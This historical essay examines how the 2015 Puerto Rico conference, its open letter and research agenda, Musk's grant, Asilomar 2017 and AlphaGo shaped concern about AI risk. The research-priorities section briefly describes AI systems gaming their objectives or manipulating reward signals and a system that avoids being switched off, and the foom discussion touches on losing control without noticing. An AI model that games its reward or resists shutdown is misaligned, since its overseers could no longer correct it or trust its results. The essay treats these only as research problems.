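By 2018 journalists took the book's importance for granted. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) said that it had an "outsized" effect on the discussion of AI, and that some would call this effect fear-mongering. Five years later, Burden's history was more cautious about the book's effect.

The people who issued the warnings tend to leave the book out when they recount them. When Hawking opened a new AI centre at Cambridge in 2016, he recalled that he "and a few others" had called for more research in 2014, and said he was glad that someone had listened (University of Cambridge, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*). He was referring to the article, not to Bostrom. Isaacson's account of how Musk came to fear AI starts with Hassabis, moves to Page and ends with the founding of OpenAI, without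 mentioning Bostrom. Musk told a similar story under oath in spring 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He traced the company's origin to Page's insult (Fortune, 2026) and said he had had "extreme concerns" about AI for a long time (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

These recollections should be discounted somewhat. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, so it suited him to describe a long-held fear and a personal break with Google. People also like to remember forming their convictions in conversation with other important people rather than by reading a popular book. But Isaacson has Hassabis's own account of his first meeting with Musk, and Hawking's article is dated April.

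## The case for the Puerto Rico conference and open letter

Soares gave *Superintelligence* a good deal of credit, but in his July 2015 piece for MIRI's supporters he wrote that "the turning point occurred in January 2015", when Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. He found the atmosphere there "electric", and he expected that some people would look back on the meeting as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment". He thought 2015 would look to outsiders like the year when AI researchers began to take the difficulties seriously.

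Soares's claim is easier to check than most claims about the book because he was talking about AI researchers, not the public or governments. Some of what he reported was new. MIRI had recently struggled to interest top researchers in its work, but Russell and Selman had now become its research advisers. Two of the field's main conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, were also about to hold their first sessions or workshops on AI safety. Soares also listed a workshop on safety and ethics at the AAAI's own conference, but that can't have resulted from Puerto Rico because it took place the same month and its organisers must have planned it in 2014.

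He had reasons to be enthusiastic. MIRI had won $300,000 in grants from the Future of Life Institute, and its summer fundraiser opened the day after he wrote. The other early witnesses were just as close to the event. In the Future of Life Institute's review of 2015, Conn (2015) writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed an open letter by the end. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which sent several researchers, was more careful, hoping that the event would "mark a noticeable step" towards a better long-term future.

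### How the conference worked

About 80 people attended the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Tallinn paid for much of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, including all three founders of DeepMind, both authors of the standard AI textbook, and both co-chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel. The guests included AAAI president Tom Dietterich, Google's general counsel, and a number of economists and lawyers. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also attended, as did Robin Hanson, who doubted much of Bostrom's argument.

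Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". SuperSummary's study guide to his 2017 book, *Life 3.0*, quotes him as saying that people should stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on research projects that could start right away. He was not sure the attendees would even be civil. In Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile, Tegmark recalls that someone advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

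The programme approached the difficult subject of an intelligence explosion gradually. Saturday began with a review talk on each of the four themes, and the afternoon covered jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning, speakers discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave aside what would happen next and whether machines would have goals, and kept those questions for a four o'clock session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Monday covered law and ethics. Both full days included more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and small discussions on the beach. Tegmark thought that by the time Bostrom spoke, people "were ready to listen to each other".

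No journalists attended. The organisers applied the Chatham House rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard without saying who said it. They also promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. The institute later posted the slides from 13 of the 17 talks but did not publish the discussions, so outsiders have to rely on participants' accounts of what people agreed on and how firmly.

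### Why private agreement might break a taboo

The most prominent warnings about AI in 2014 came from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. An AI researcher who agreed with them in public risked looking naive, or disloyal to colleagues who were tired of questions about killer robots. A taboo like this can survive even if most of the people who follow it don't believe in it. In a hypothetical group of 80 researchers, 50 might privately think the control of advanced AI deserves some work, while each of them guesses that only five others agree. All 50 keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as evidence that the guess was right.

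A meeting can correct that mistake in a way that another warning from Stephen Hawking could not, because participants learn what other AI researchers think. Each participant hears respected colleagues treat the question as serious and sees that everyone else in the room has heard them too. Confidentiality makes it less risky to speak first. People who were not there can then learn from a signed letter that these researchers take the question seriously. On this account, the conference could have changed how researchers behaved without changing their own views on the question.

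The best evidence of a change is the contrast with 2009. Selman had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel and Tom Mitchell had been a member, and both gave talks in Puerto Rico. Khatchadourian also contrasts the two meetings, noting that the first ended in scepticism and the second in a call for research.

But he also describes the progress in AI in between, which offers a rival explanation. From about 2010, deep learning broke one record after another. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations without understanding. He is in the group photograph from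 Puerto Rico, taken about two months after Google's announcement. Mitchell told Khatchadourian that 25 years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew, but that he no longer did. Russell said that nearly all the colleagues he talked to had seen progress they did not expect.

Researchers who had just been surprised by progress in their own field were probably easier to persuade than the AAAI panel had been, and the same meeting might have gone badly in 2011. The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2015 that it had held the conference because of growing concern, so the meeting was partly a result of the change that Soares credited it with causing.

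Soares was surprised by how little opposition he met in San Juan, but a sympathetic committee had chosen the guests, and anyone who thought the subject ridiculous had little reason to spend the first weekend of January there. The agreement at the conference is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. The letter is better evidence, because people who had not attended could sign it or refuse.

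### A letter about "pitfalls"

The institute released the letter on 11 January, according to *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute had drafted it, together with a longer document on research priorities. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is remarkably mild. Most of its four paragraphs cover the history and promise of AI research. The signatories write that the benefits could be huge, perhaps even the end of disease and poverty, so it is important to study how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommend more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

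The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, nor does it use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". Hawking signed it in January, but it contains nothing like the warning in an article he had signed eight months earlier, which was about what could be the worst mistake in history.

The priorities document is more explicit. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, take up short-term problems before long-term ones. They ask for forecasts of which jobs machines will take over and when, and for research on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. They also ask whether anyone can define an autonomous weapon precisely enough to ban it. For computer scientists, they divide the work into four areas, and they go through the same four again for the long term:

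| Area | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving that a system which rewrites itself will stay reliable |
| Validity: "Did I build the right system?" | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | A capable system that manipulates its own reward signal |
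| Security | Keeping attackers out | Containing a system that might itself misbehave |
| Control: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Passing control of a vehicle between computer and driver | A system that avoids letting people switch it off |

This arrangement probably did as much as anything to make the subject acceptable, because a specialist in verification could start with the cars and move on to the self-rewriting systems without changing fields or claiming to believe in superintelligence.

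The vacuum cleaner example shows how verification and validity differ. A proof about a program has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions *φ*, then the behaviour satisfies requirements *ψ*". Even if the proof is flawless, the machine can be useless or harmful, because *φ* may be false in the real world or *ψ* may be the wrong requirement. If *ψ* is "collect as much dirt as possible", emptying the dust on to the carpet and collecting it again is a perfect strategy. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Nobody can prove that *ψ* is the right requirement, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check it against. Bostrom's worry about superintelligence is the same problem of wrongly specified goals.

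The long-term half includes problems that MIRI had been working on. A system that improves itself would need assurance that its next version is reliable. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent, and the drafters did not know whether this limit could be overcome. They also ask for research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being switched off or changed, and cite Omohundro's argument about self-protection.

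The drafters justify this work by comparing it to home insurance. A homeowner need not think a fire likely to buy a policy, and a modest research budget requires only that the probability of human-level AI soon is not negligible. This is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's conclusion that disaster is likely unless people take great care. Even the phrase "threaten humanity" appears only in a quotation from Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study, just after the drafters quote the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

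Despite this mildness, some people called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) reported this in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the agenda, and wrote that they "vigorously contest" the description.

### Who signed

On the day of its release, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories, including Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, DeepMind's three founders, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. That is close to the number of people at the conference, and Conn says nearly all of them signed, so the first signatories were mostly attendees. An early press report, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, put the number at more than 1,000, and the Future of Humanity Institute soon reported more than 5,000. The AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter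 in December as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note reporting nearly 7,000 signatories, including many AAAI fellows. The count on the institute's website eventually reached 11,251.

Most of the growth therefore came early, and the thousands of later signatures are weak evidence about AI researchers, because people outside the field could also sign. A few dozen names matter more. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, were the best-known figures in deep learning. All three signed, though none of them is in the conference photograph. Jen-Hsun Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia, also signed.

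Oren Etzioni, who accused those who feared AI of a "Frankenstein complex", also signed, and his signature makes the list hardest to interpret. Signing was consistent with his views, since the letter said only that research on robust and beneficial AI was important and timely. He and a colleague had written that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", a line the priorities document quotes. The letter united people who feared extinction and people who found that fear silly because both wanted this research.

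Many readers nevertheless took the letter as a warning. CIO reported that it addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", which fairly describes the institute's purpose but not the letter's text.

In July 2015, a second letter from the same institute called for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to Conn, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun, Norvig and Etzioni. So these researchers were willing to back a blunt demand when they thought the danger was real and near. In January, nobody had asked them to support one about superintelligence, and it is doubtful that most of them would have agreed.

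### Musk's pledge

At the end of the conference, Musk told the participants that he would give the institute $10 million for research. Tegmark described the announcement as the climax of the meeting. The public learned of it on 15 January, four days after the letter came out. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes Musk's reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. The letter did not use the word "safety", so Musk, like the journalists, read more into it than its text contained.

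Musk's pledge is the firmest consequence of the conference, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on how people remember the mood. It doesn't show that the meeting made Musk worried, since he had been worried since 2012 and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre. He also co-founded OpenAI before the end of the year, which suggests that he would have funded something anyway. The conference probably determined the form of the gift. The money went into an open competition for researchers, and a panel of experts judged the proposals. If the computer scientists at the meeting hadn't said there was work they could do, the money might just as easily have gone to more warnings or to a laboratory.

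About 300 research teams quickly applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. Any new fund attracts applicants, and professors can describe existing work in a funder's terms. But a year earlier, two small institutes had been doing almost all the work called AI safety, and few academics would have known where to apply even if they had wanted to.

### What the signatories were endorsing

The most useful evidence from this period comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project then run by GiveWell's staff, partly because the staff wrote down their doubts. They were already looking into AI risk before the conference, and had interviewed Russell, Mitchell and Dietterich early in 2014. When they heard about the meeting in Puerto Rico, they paused the inquiry, except for keeping up with major new publications such as Bostrom's book, and attended. By March 2015, they had made AI one of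 their priorities. In their review, which GiveWell published in August, they said they had tried hard to find sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks, both at the conference and by approaching senior computer scientists, and had found the arguments they heard largely unconvincing.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praises the conference even more warmly, as one that was organised quickly, brought together an impressive group and "led to a decisive result". It calls the competition that followed the first formal call for proposals in the field, and explains why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 of its own. For at least one important funder, the conference was well timed and pointed towards a particular grant.

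In the August review, however, the staff were much less sure about the letter. They were uncertain how far the signatories saw themselves as supporting the idea that loss of control was worth researching. It was one of many topics in an attached document, and a busy professor may have signed without reading that far. The staff argued that they should take the risk more seriously either way. If the signatories did mean to endorse the research, that was expert support. If not, people well placed to examine the question had signed without engaging with it, and a neglected risk is a reason to invest in preparation.

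This reasoning is less circular than it looks, even though no answer could have reassured them. The first reading bears on how serious the problem is and the second on how few people are working on it, and a donor should care about both. Only the first would be evidence of a turning point, because it would mean that concern among AI researchers had risen. On the second, thousands of people approved a sensible-sounding sentence and then carried on with their work as before. Open Philanthropy's staff had been at the conference and could talk to the signatories, but seven months later they still could not tell which reading was right.

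Soares, Conn and Open Philanthropy were not neutral observers either, and their openly disclosed connections mean they can hardly count as three independent witnesses to the conference's success. MIRI's former executive director was now an analyst at GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document and helped to run the grant competition, was a friend of an analyst who took part in the funding decision. The Future of Life Institute's staff read the grant write-up before it was published.

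After the first round of the competition, the institute also gave Open Philanthropy an optimistic estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had received. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the field was strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the estimate had implied. They attributed this to the institute's awkward position of advising them while asking them for money. The institute's accounts of its own conference deserve similar caution.

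### Asilomar two years later

If the Puerto Rico conference broke a taboo, the taboo should have been weaker afterwards. The institute held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attended and described it in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on Slate Star Codex. He called the event partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research" and reported that a talk on "breaking the taboo" was especially well received. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of AI safety from his professor, then later discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too.

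The story is an almost perfect example of the silence that the Puerto Rico meeting was supposed to end. Alexander does not say when it took place, and the two men may have been hiding their views from each other before 2015. Still, a speaker in 2017 thought the taboo needed breaking, and the audience applauded in agreement. The most likely interpretation is that Puerto Rico made the subject safe for people as eminent as Russell and Dietterich, who already had little to fear, while junior researchers without permanent jobs stayed cautious for at least a while longer.

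Alexander also noticed that the organisers placed an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on the less controversial topics of autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and unemployment, so that guests could tell their friends they had come for the rest. The Puerto Rico programme was arranged in the same way. He thought the strategy worked and brought in prestigious researchers, including many public sceptics of superintelligence. In his judgement, the conference was very good at making everyone know that everyone valued alignment research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

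He meant this partly as a joke, but it describes the main weakness in the case for Puerto Rico. A false impression of agreement can still influence people, because a student who believes that her department approves of a subject will choose it more readily. But if the impression was false, signatures and applause are poor evidence of how many researchers were worried. Asilomar is an uncertain test of Puerto Rico's effect for another reason. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol ten months before, and its makers were among the celebrities at the conference, so some of the new openness may have been due to them rather than to Puerto Rico.

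The participants at Asilomar agreed on 23 principles for AI. Alexander found most of them "generic platitudes", though at some tables people nearly came to blows over them. A few went well beyond the 2015 letter. One was that advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it with matching care. The institute quoted this principle in its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The work that began in Puerto Rico lasted in the sense that the same organisation was still gathering signatures and building on its earlier texts eight years later.

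The response in 2023 was much larger. The pause letter, published four months after ChatGPT's release, drew more than 30,000 signatures for a far more drastic request than the 2015 letter had made. Two months later, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both had signed the 2015 letter, which was about pitfalls, and perhaps that made the 2023 statement easier to sign, but it had not led either of them to say anything comparable in the eight years between.

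### Who was not in the room

Some scholars object to these meetings because they think the meetings were effective. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the 2017 Asilomar conference, which they treat as a sequel to Puerto Rico, let a small, wealthy and mostly white group set the agenda for everyone else by deciding which dangers counted. The public could read the principles the group published but had no say in what the experts discussed. Blue and Hogan note that several prominent critics of AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble, were absent. In their view, talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from surveillance, discrimination and the power of the companies that build AI.

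The case for the Puerto Rico conference draws on the biologists' meeting at Asilomar in 1975. Paul Berg, who organised that meeting, later warned that this kind of self-regulation works only while scientists from publicly funded institutions are in charge, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By his standard, Puerto Rico was already doubtful, because five of the eleven members of its scientific committee worked for Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, or Microsoft.

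The organisers answer that experts have to understand one another before they can help anyone else. Blue and Hogan quote the institute's belief that meetings of experts from industry and academia can "significantly improve common understanding and improve our collective future". The institute explained that it had kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico meeting so that people could speak candidly. This defence is weaker for a meeting that writes principles for the whole of society, but it is reasonable for one meant to change what AI researchers felt able to say, since many of the leading ones worked for companies and would not have thought aloud in front of reporters.

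The charge that the organisers ignored present harms is weak in the case of Puerto Rico. Two of the conference's four themes were the economy and the law, and the priorities document recommends research on privacy and on inequality "along lines of race, class, and gender". But the critics are right that the organisers chose both the themes and the guests, and no serving government official appears among the speakers and panellists.

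Blue and Hogan are also useful sources on influence because they have no wish to flatter the institute and took none of its money. They consider the Asilomar principles harmful but still report that these were among the first public principles for AI and helped set the agenda for the many frameworks that followed. This is evidence for the influence of the 2017 conference, and for that of Puerto Rico only to the extent that the 2017 conference depended on it.

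## The case for AlphaGo

In March 2016, tens of millions of people watched live online as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Bostrom and the Puerto Rico letter had made arguments about machines that nobody had yet built, but anyone who could follow a score could now see a machine winning at a game in which people had expected humans to stay ahead for years. If the experts had been so wrong about Go, they might also be wrong that human-level AI was distant.

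The match changed at least one person's mind, and such a change is hard to document among Bostrom's readers. *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future* (2016), a blog post from that April, was written by a former sceptic who said "now I am worried that AI might be for real". Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, quotes Lee as now calling the match "a definitive preview of the AI era". Hassabis also dates the modern era in AI from the match, though he runs the company that won.

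He also repeats DeepMind's claim that over 200 million people watched. Just after the match, Google reported that tens of millions had watched live streams in China, and that a hashtag about the match had drawn 200 million page views on the social network Weibo. Someone may later have mistaken those page views for viewers. Tens of millions is a safer estimate, and Taylor (2016) also gave it in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, in the *London Review of Books*. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* puts the peak YouTube audience for the first game at 99,896. That counts only people watching at one moment, and China blocks YouTube, but it suggests that most of the live audience was in East Asia.

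### How the program chose its moves

Go is hard for computers because it has so many possible games. If a player has about *b* legal moves each turn and a game lasts *d* turns, there are roughly *b^d* ways to play it. In chess, *b* is about 35 and *d* is about 80, which gives a number with over 120 digits. In Go, *b* is about 250 and *d* is about 150, which gives a number with about 360 digits. No computer can search every possible game, so a program must consider only some moves and judge positions before the game is over.

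Nobody knew how to write a good rule for judging a Go position. The best programs before AlphaGo played many partly random games from a position to the end and counted the wins, a method known as Monte Carlo search. In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto still hoped, in *Go-bot, Go*, that randomness would let computers master the game. But the method had stalled at the level of strong amateurs. The chess news site ChessBase explained that doubling a program's computing power brought a useful gain in chess but very little in Go.

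DeepMind added two neural networks, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The *policy network* proposes moves. The team trained it on 30 million positions from games between people on an internet server until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier attempt. They then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it after each game to make winning play more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

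The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved copy had played against itself. When the team had instead taken many positions from the same game, the network memorised the results and did badly on unfamiliar positions.

A tree search combined the two. AlphaGo explored possible continuations again and again, at each step following the move with the highest value of

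*Q + u*, where *u* is proportional to *P / (1 + N)*

Here *Q* is the average result of the explorations that have gone through the move, *P* is the policy network's estimate of how likely a strong human is to play it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with *P* = 0.2 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.2, which falls to 0.02 after nine tries. The search therefore favored the moves a strong human was likely to play at first, and gradually relied more on its own results. When the program reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the outcome of one quick game played to the end. After searching, it played the move it had tried most often.

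This helps explain move 37 of the second game, which commentators at first took for a mistake. The policy network put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, so the move started with almost no bonus. AlphaGo could choose it only because its own evaluations outweighed the record of human play. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where the program needed it. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

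In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) is less impressed. She teaches the method at Cornell University and mostly agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", because its parts were fairly standard. Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game, also had odds of 1 in 10,000, so an improbable move does not show that a player is superhuman. Still, AlphaGo had found a good move by going against what people had taught it, and millions of viewers saw it happen.

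### Was the win ten years early?

AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought this was "at least a decade away". When AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind* attributed the same forecast to computer scientists and futurists in general.

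People's actual forecasts varied much more. *Notch one more for computers* cites the most pessimistic, from the *New York Times* in 1997. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) collects several others.

| Made in | Forecaster | When a computer would beat the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *The New York Times* | Perhaps in a hundred years or more |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, a programmer | In four years, if the trend continued |
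| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone | In perhaps ten years |
| 2014 | Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | In about a decade, if programs kept gaining one rank a year |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI | Within five years |

Yamashita was off by only one year, and Bowling was right. The "decade" comes mainly from Coulom, who added that he did not like to make predictions, and from rules of thumb like Bostrom's. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question. January's news also surprised people who followed the subject more than the match itself did. Just before the match, forecasters on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Google wrote that the result had surprised everyone, including Google, but the physicist Steve Hsu (2020) reports that David Silver, who led the project,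 had predicted that AlphaGo might lose one game. Silver knew of "holes" in its play that appeared in roughly one game in five.

Brundage published his analysis on 8 March, the day before the first game, so it concerns the victory over Fan Hui. He argued that much of the apparent leap came from hardware and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had used. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the older programs. Its Elo rating rose from about 2,200 in that version to well over 3,000 in the largest, and a lead of 800 points means winning about 99 games in 100. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. After allowing for these differences, Brundage could not tell whether AlphaGo had departed from the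 trend.

Brundage may have overstated the role of hardware. By his own figures, the biggest version of Facebook's program used 64 graphics processors but reached only a good amateur standard. That was eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo that won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Facebook's program had fewer ordinary processors, so the comparison is not exact, but DeepMind's method clearly mattered. Brundage was right that a win was coming. Facebook's program and a new version of Zen, another Go program, were improving quickly with neural networks. Without DeepMind, a computer would probably have beaten the best players a few years later, perhaps with a smaller audience.

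Brundage's less dramatic account is not especially reassuring. If more processors could take the same program from amateur to professional strength, a company could buy progress, and nothing about the human level would stop that progress. Brundage used the relationship between hardware and rating to estimate the effect of the longer thinking time in the coming match, and found that extra computation alone might bring AlphaGo up to Lee's level. He called the win a reminder that "human-level" is "not a magical stopping point for intelligence".

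### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden jumps

Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, thought the match showed how suddenly AI might overtake people. AlphaGo had beaten a European champion in October, and by March it was beating one of the best players in the world. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) recalled Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars, and joked that Mars had gone from its first person to overcrowding in five months. He expected AI to spend very little time near the human level in any skill. One company with a good idea had also overtaken every other maker of Go programs without their help. He and Hanson had argued in 2008 over whether one project could leap ahead of the rest of the world in this way, which they called "foom".

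Yudkowsky also saw the games as a small example of how people could lose control without noticing. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. Professionals judged the early games by visible territory and thought they were close, but Lee's chances may have been shrinking all along. Yudkowsky added that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength, since it probably had no model of human opponents. But he thought the games showed that someone facing a cleverer adversary may not learn that anything is wrong until the end.

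Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after making some plainly bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this at least partly invalidated what he had written, because the games might have looked close due to a quirk of the search method. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", a case that MIRI had not tried to think through in much detail.

Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a single product often jumps ahead of its rivals, while a whole economy grows steadily because it combines the work of many firms. He argued that AlphaGo resembled a product, and not an obviously unusual one, whereas a machine able to do most human work would resemble an economy. He asked those who expected a sudden leap to compile data on many software projects and show that AI programs improve in larger and more general steps than other software.

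The dispute resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and became superhuman after three days of playing itself. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that reality had turned out more extreme than his position, and he had lost money betting against the speed of progress. Hanson answered that DeepMind had found another simple, general tool, but that most real problems need complicated combinations of many tools.

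By the end of 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was arguing that AI would progress gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* accepts that AlphaGo was a real break from earlier Go programs, but Christiano could point to chess programs, which had improved smoothly for decades. Progress in Go also looks more gradual over a longer period. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's best point, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in performance. Bostrom had already noticed how little of the technology was new in January 2016, when he called it "very much continuous" with earlier work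 in a press article reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse of How Powerful AI Will Be* (2016).

Both sides accepted most of the facts about Go but disagreed about how far they applied to general intelligence, a question the match could not settle. Yudkowsky became more confident in a fear he had held for years, but Hanson still did not share it.

### Interest, investment and concern

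AlphaGo aroused interest, but some of it was in the game of Go rather than AI. Google reported a jump in American searches for the game's rules and a surge in sales of Go boards in Korea. Viewers could not try the program themselves, and after the streams ended they could do little except read about it. ChatGPT's users in 2022 could test its abilities on their own work every day.

Concern is harder to find, except in South Korea. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites headlines there about the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and a Go correspondent's report that the evening after one defeat was gloomy and many people drank. Elsewhere, commentators mostly discussed other dangers. An article in The Conversation said that the technology did not threaten humanity, and that readers should worry instead about programs that learn to influence what people buy and believe.

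Even the Future of Life Institute, which had good reason to use the match to raise concern about advanced AI, made little attempt to do so. In *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, published on its website a week after the last game, Conn (2016) wrote that AI researchers were not worried that AlphaGo would soon lead to humanity's destruction, but that jobs were "another story". She also cited a British Science Association poll, reported that month, in which more people feared for jobs than for humanity's survival. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whom she interviewed, thought that stirring up fear about the future distracted people from present problems with bias, privacy and security.

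Russell told Conn that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought" and that he was glad the score had not been 5–0. The match had changed his expectations of what machines could do, but he was already concerned about AI, so the 2016 survey of researchers is a better guide to what his profession thought.

### The Korean and Chinese plans

On 17 March, two days after the last game, South Korea's President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would spend one trillion won on AI over five years, which GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* converts to about $840 million. Several companies were to set up a research institute near Seoul, with government money for its core projects. Park credited the match, and Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her calling Korean society lucky because the "AlphaGo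 shock" had taught it how much AI mattered "before it is too late".

By "too late", Park meant too late to compete. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes a report in *Nature* that the match had caused widespread public concern about what AI could do, as well as headlines about the country falling behind in an important industry. The government's response addressed the second worry. Park called AI a potential blessing and set up a council to make research more productive, and academics complained about how much of the money would go to industry. Officials can hardly have designed a five-year programme and a joint institute in two days, so the match probably sped up or enlarged something already in preparation. This is still the clearest case of AlphaGo influencing a government, but it pushed the government towards building AI faster.

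In July 2017, sixteen months after the Seoul match, China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The science minister had said in March that officials were already drafting a plan, two months before Ke Jie's defeat, which people often connect with it. Lee's defeat is a more likely influence, and academics who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that it had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The plan is mostly about research, industry and national strength, but it briefly calls for laws, ethical norms and ways to assess the safety of AI systems. The Chinese word it uses for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

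### The safety work of 2016

Safety research expanded in the months after the match. In June, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which presented the risk of accidents as a set of practical problems in machine learning. In August, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. DeepMind also assembled a safety team that year. The timing alone is weak evidence that AlphaGo's victory prompted any of this work.

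The timing fits "Concrete Problems" best, since three months is long enough to write a paper. Its opening list of recent advances includes Go, computer vision, video games and self-driving cars. But its main example is a cleaning robot, and one of its five problems is a machine that gets its reward by cheating, much like the vacuum cleaner in the Puerto Rico priorities document.

Russell's research centre would have taken longer to arrange, and the evidence here doesn't suggest that AlphaGo inspired it. Open Philanthropy, which paid for most of the centre, had made AI a priority in March 2015, and Russell had been speaking and writing about the problem since at least 2014. His reaction to the match was also rather cool. He told Conn that there was nothing "radically new" in AlphaGo's design. He had hoped for a program that broke the game into parts, as human players do, because a machine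 in the real world would probably have to work that way.

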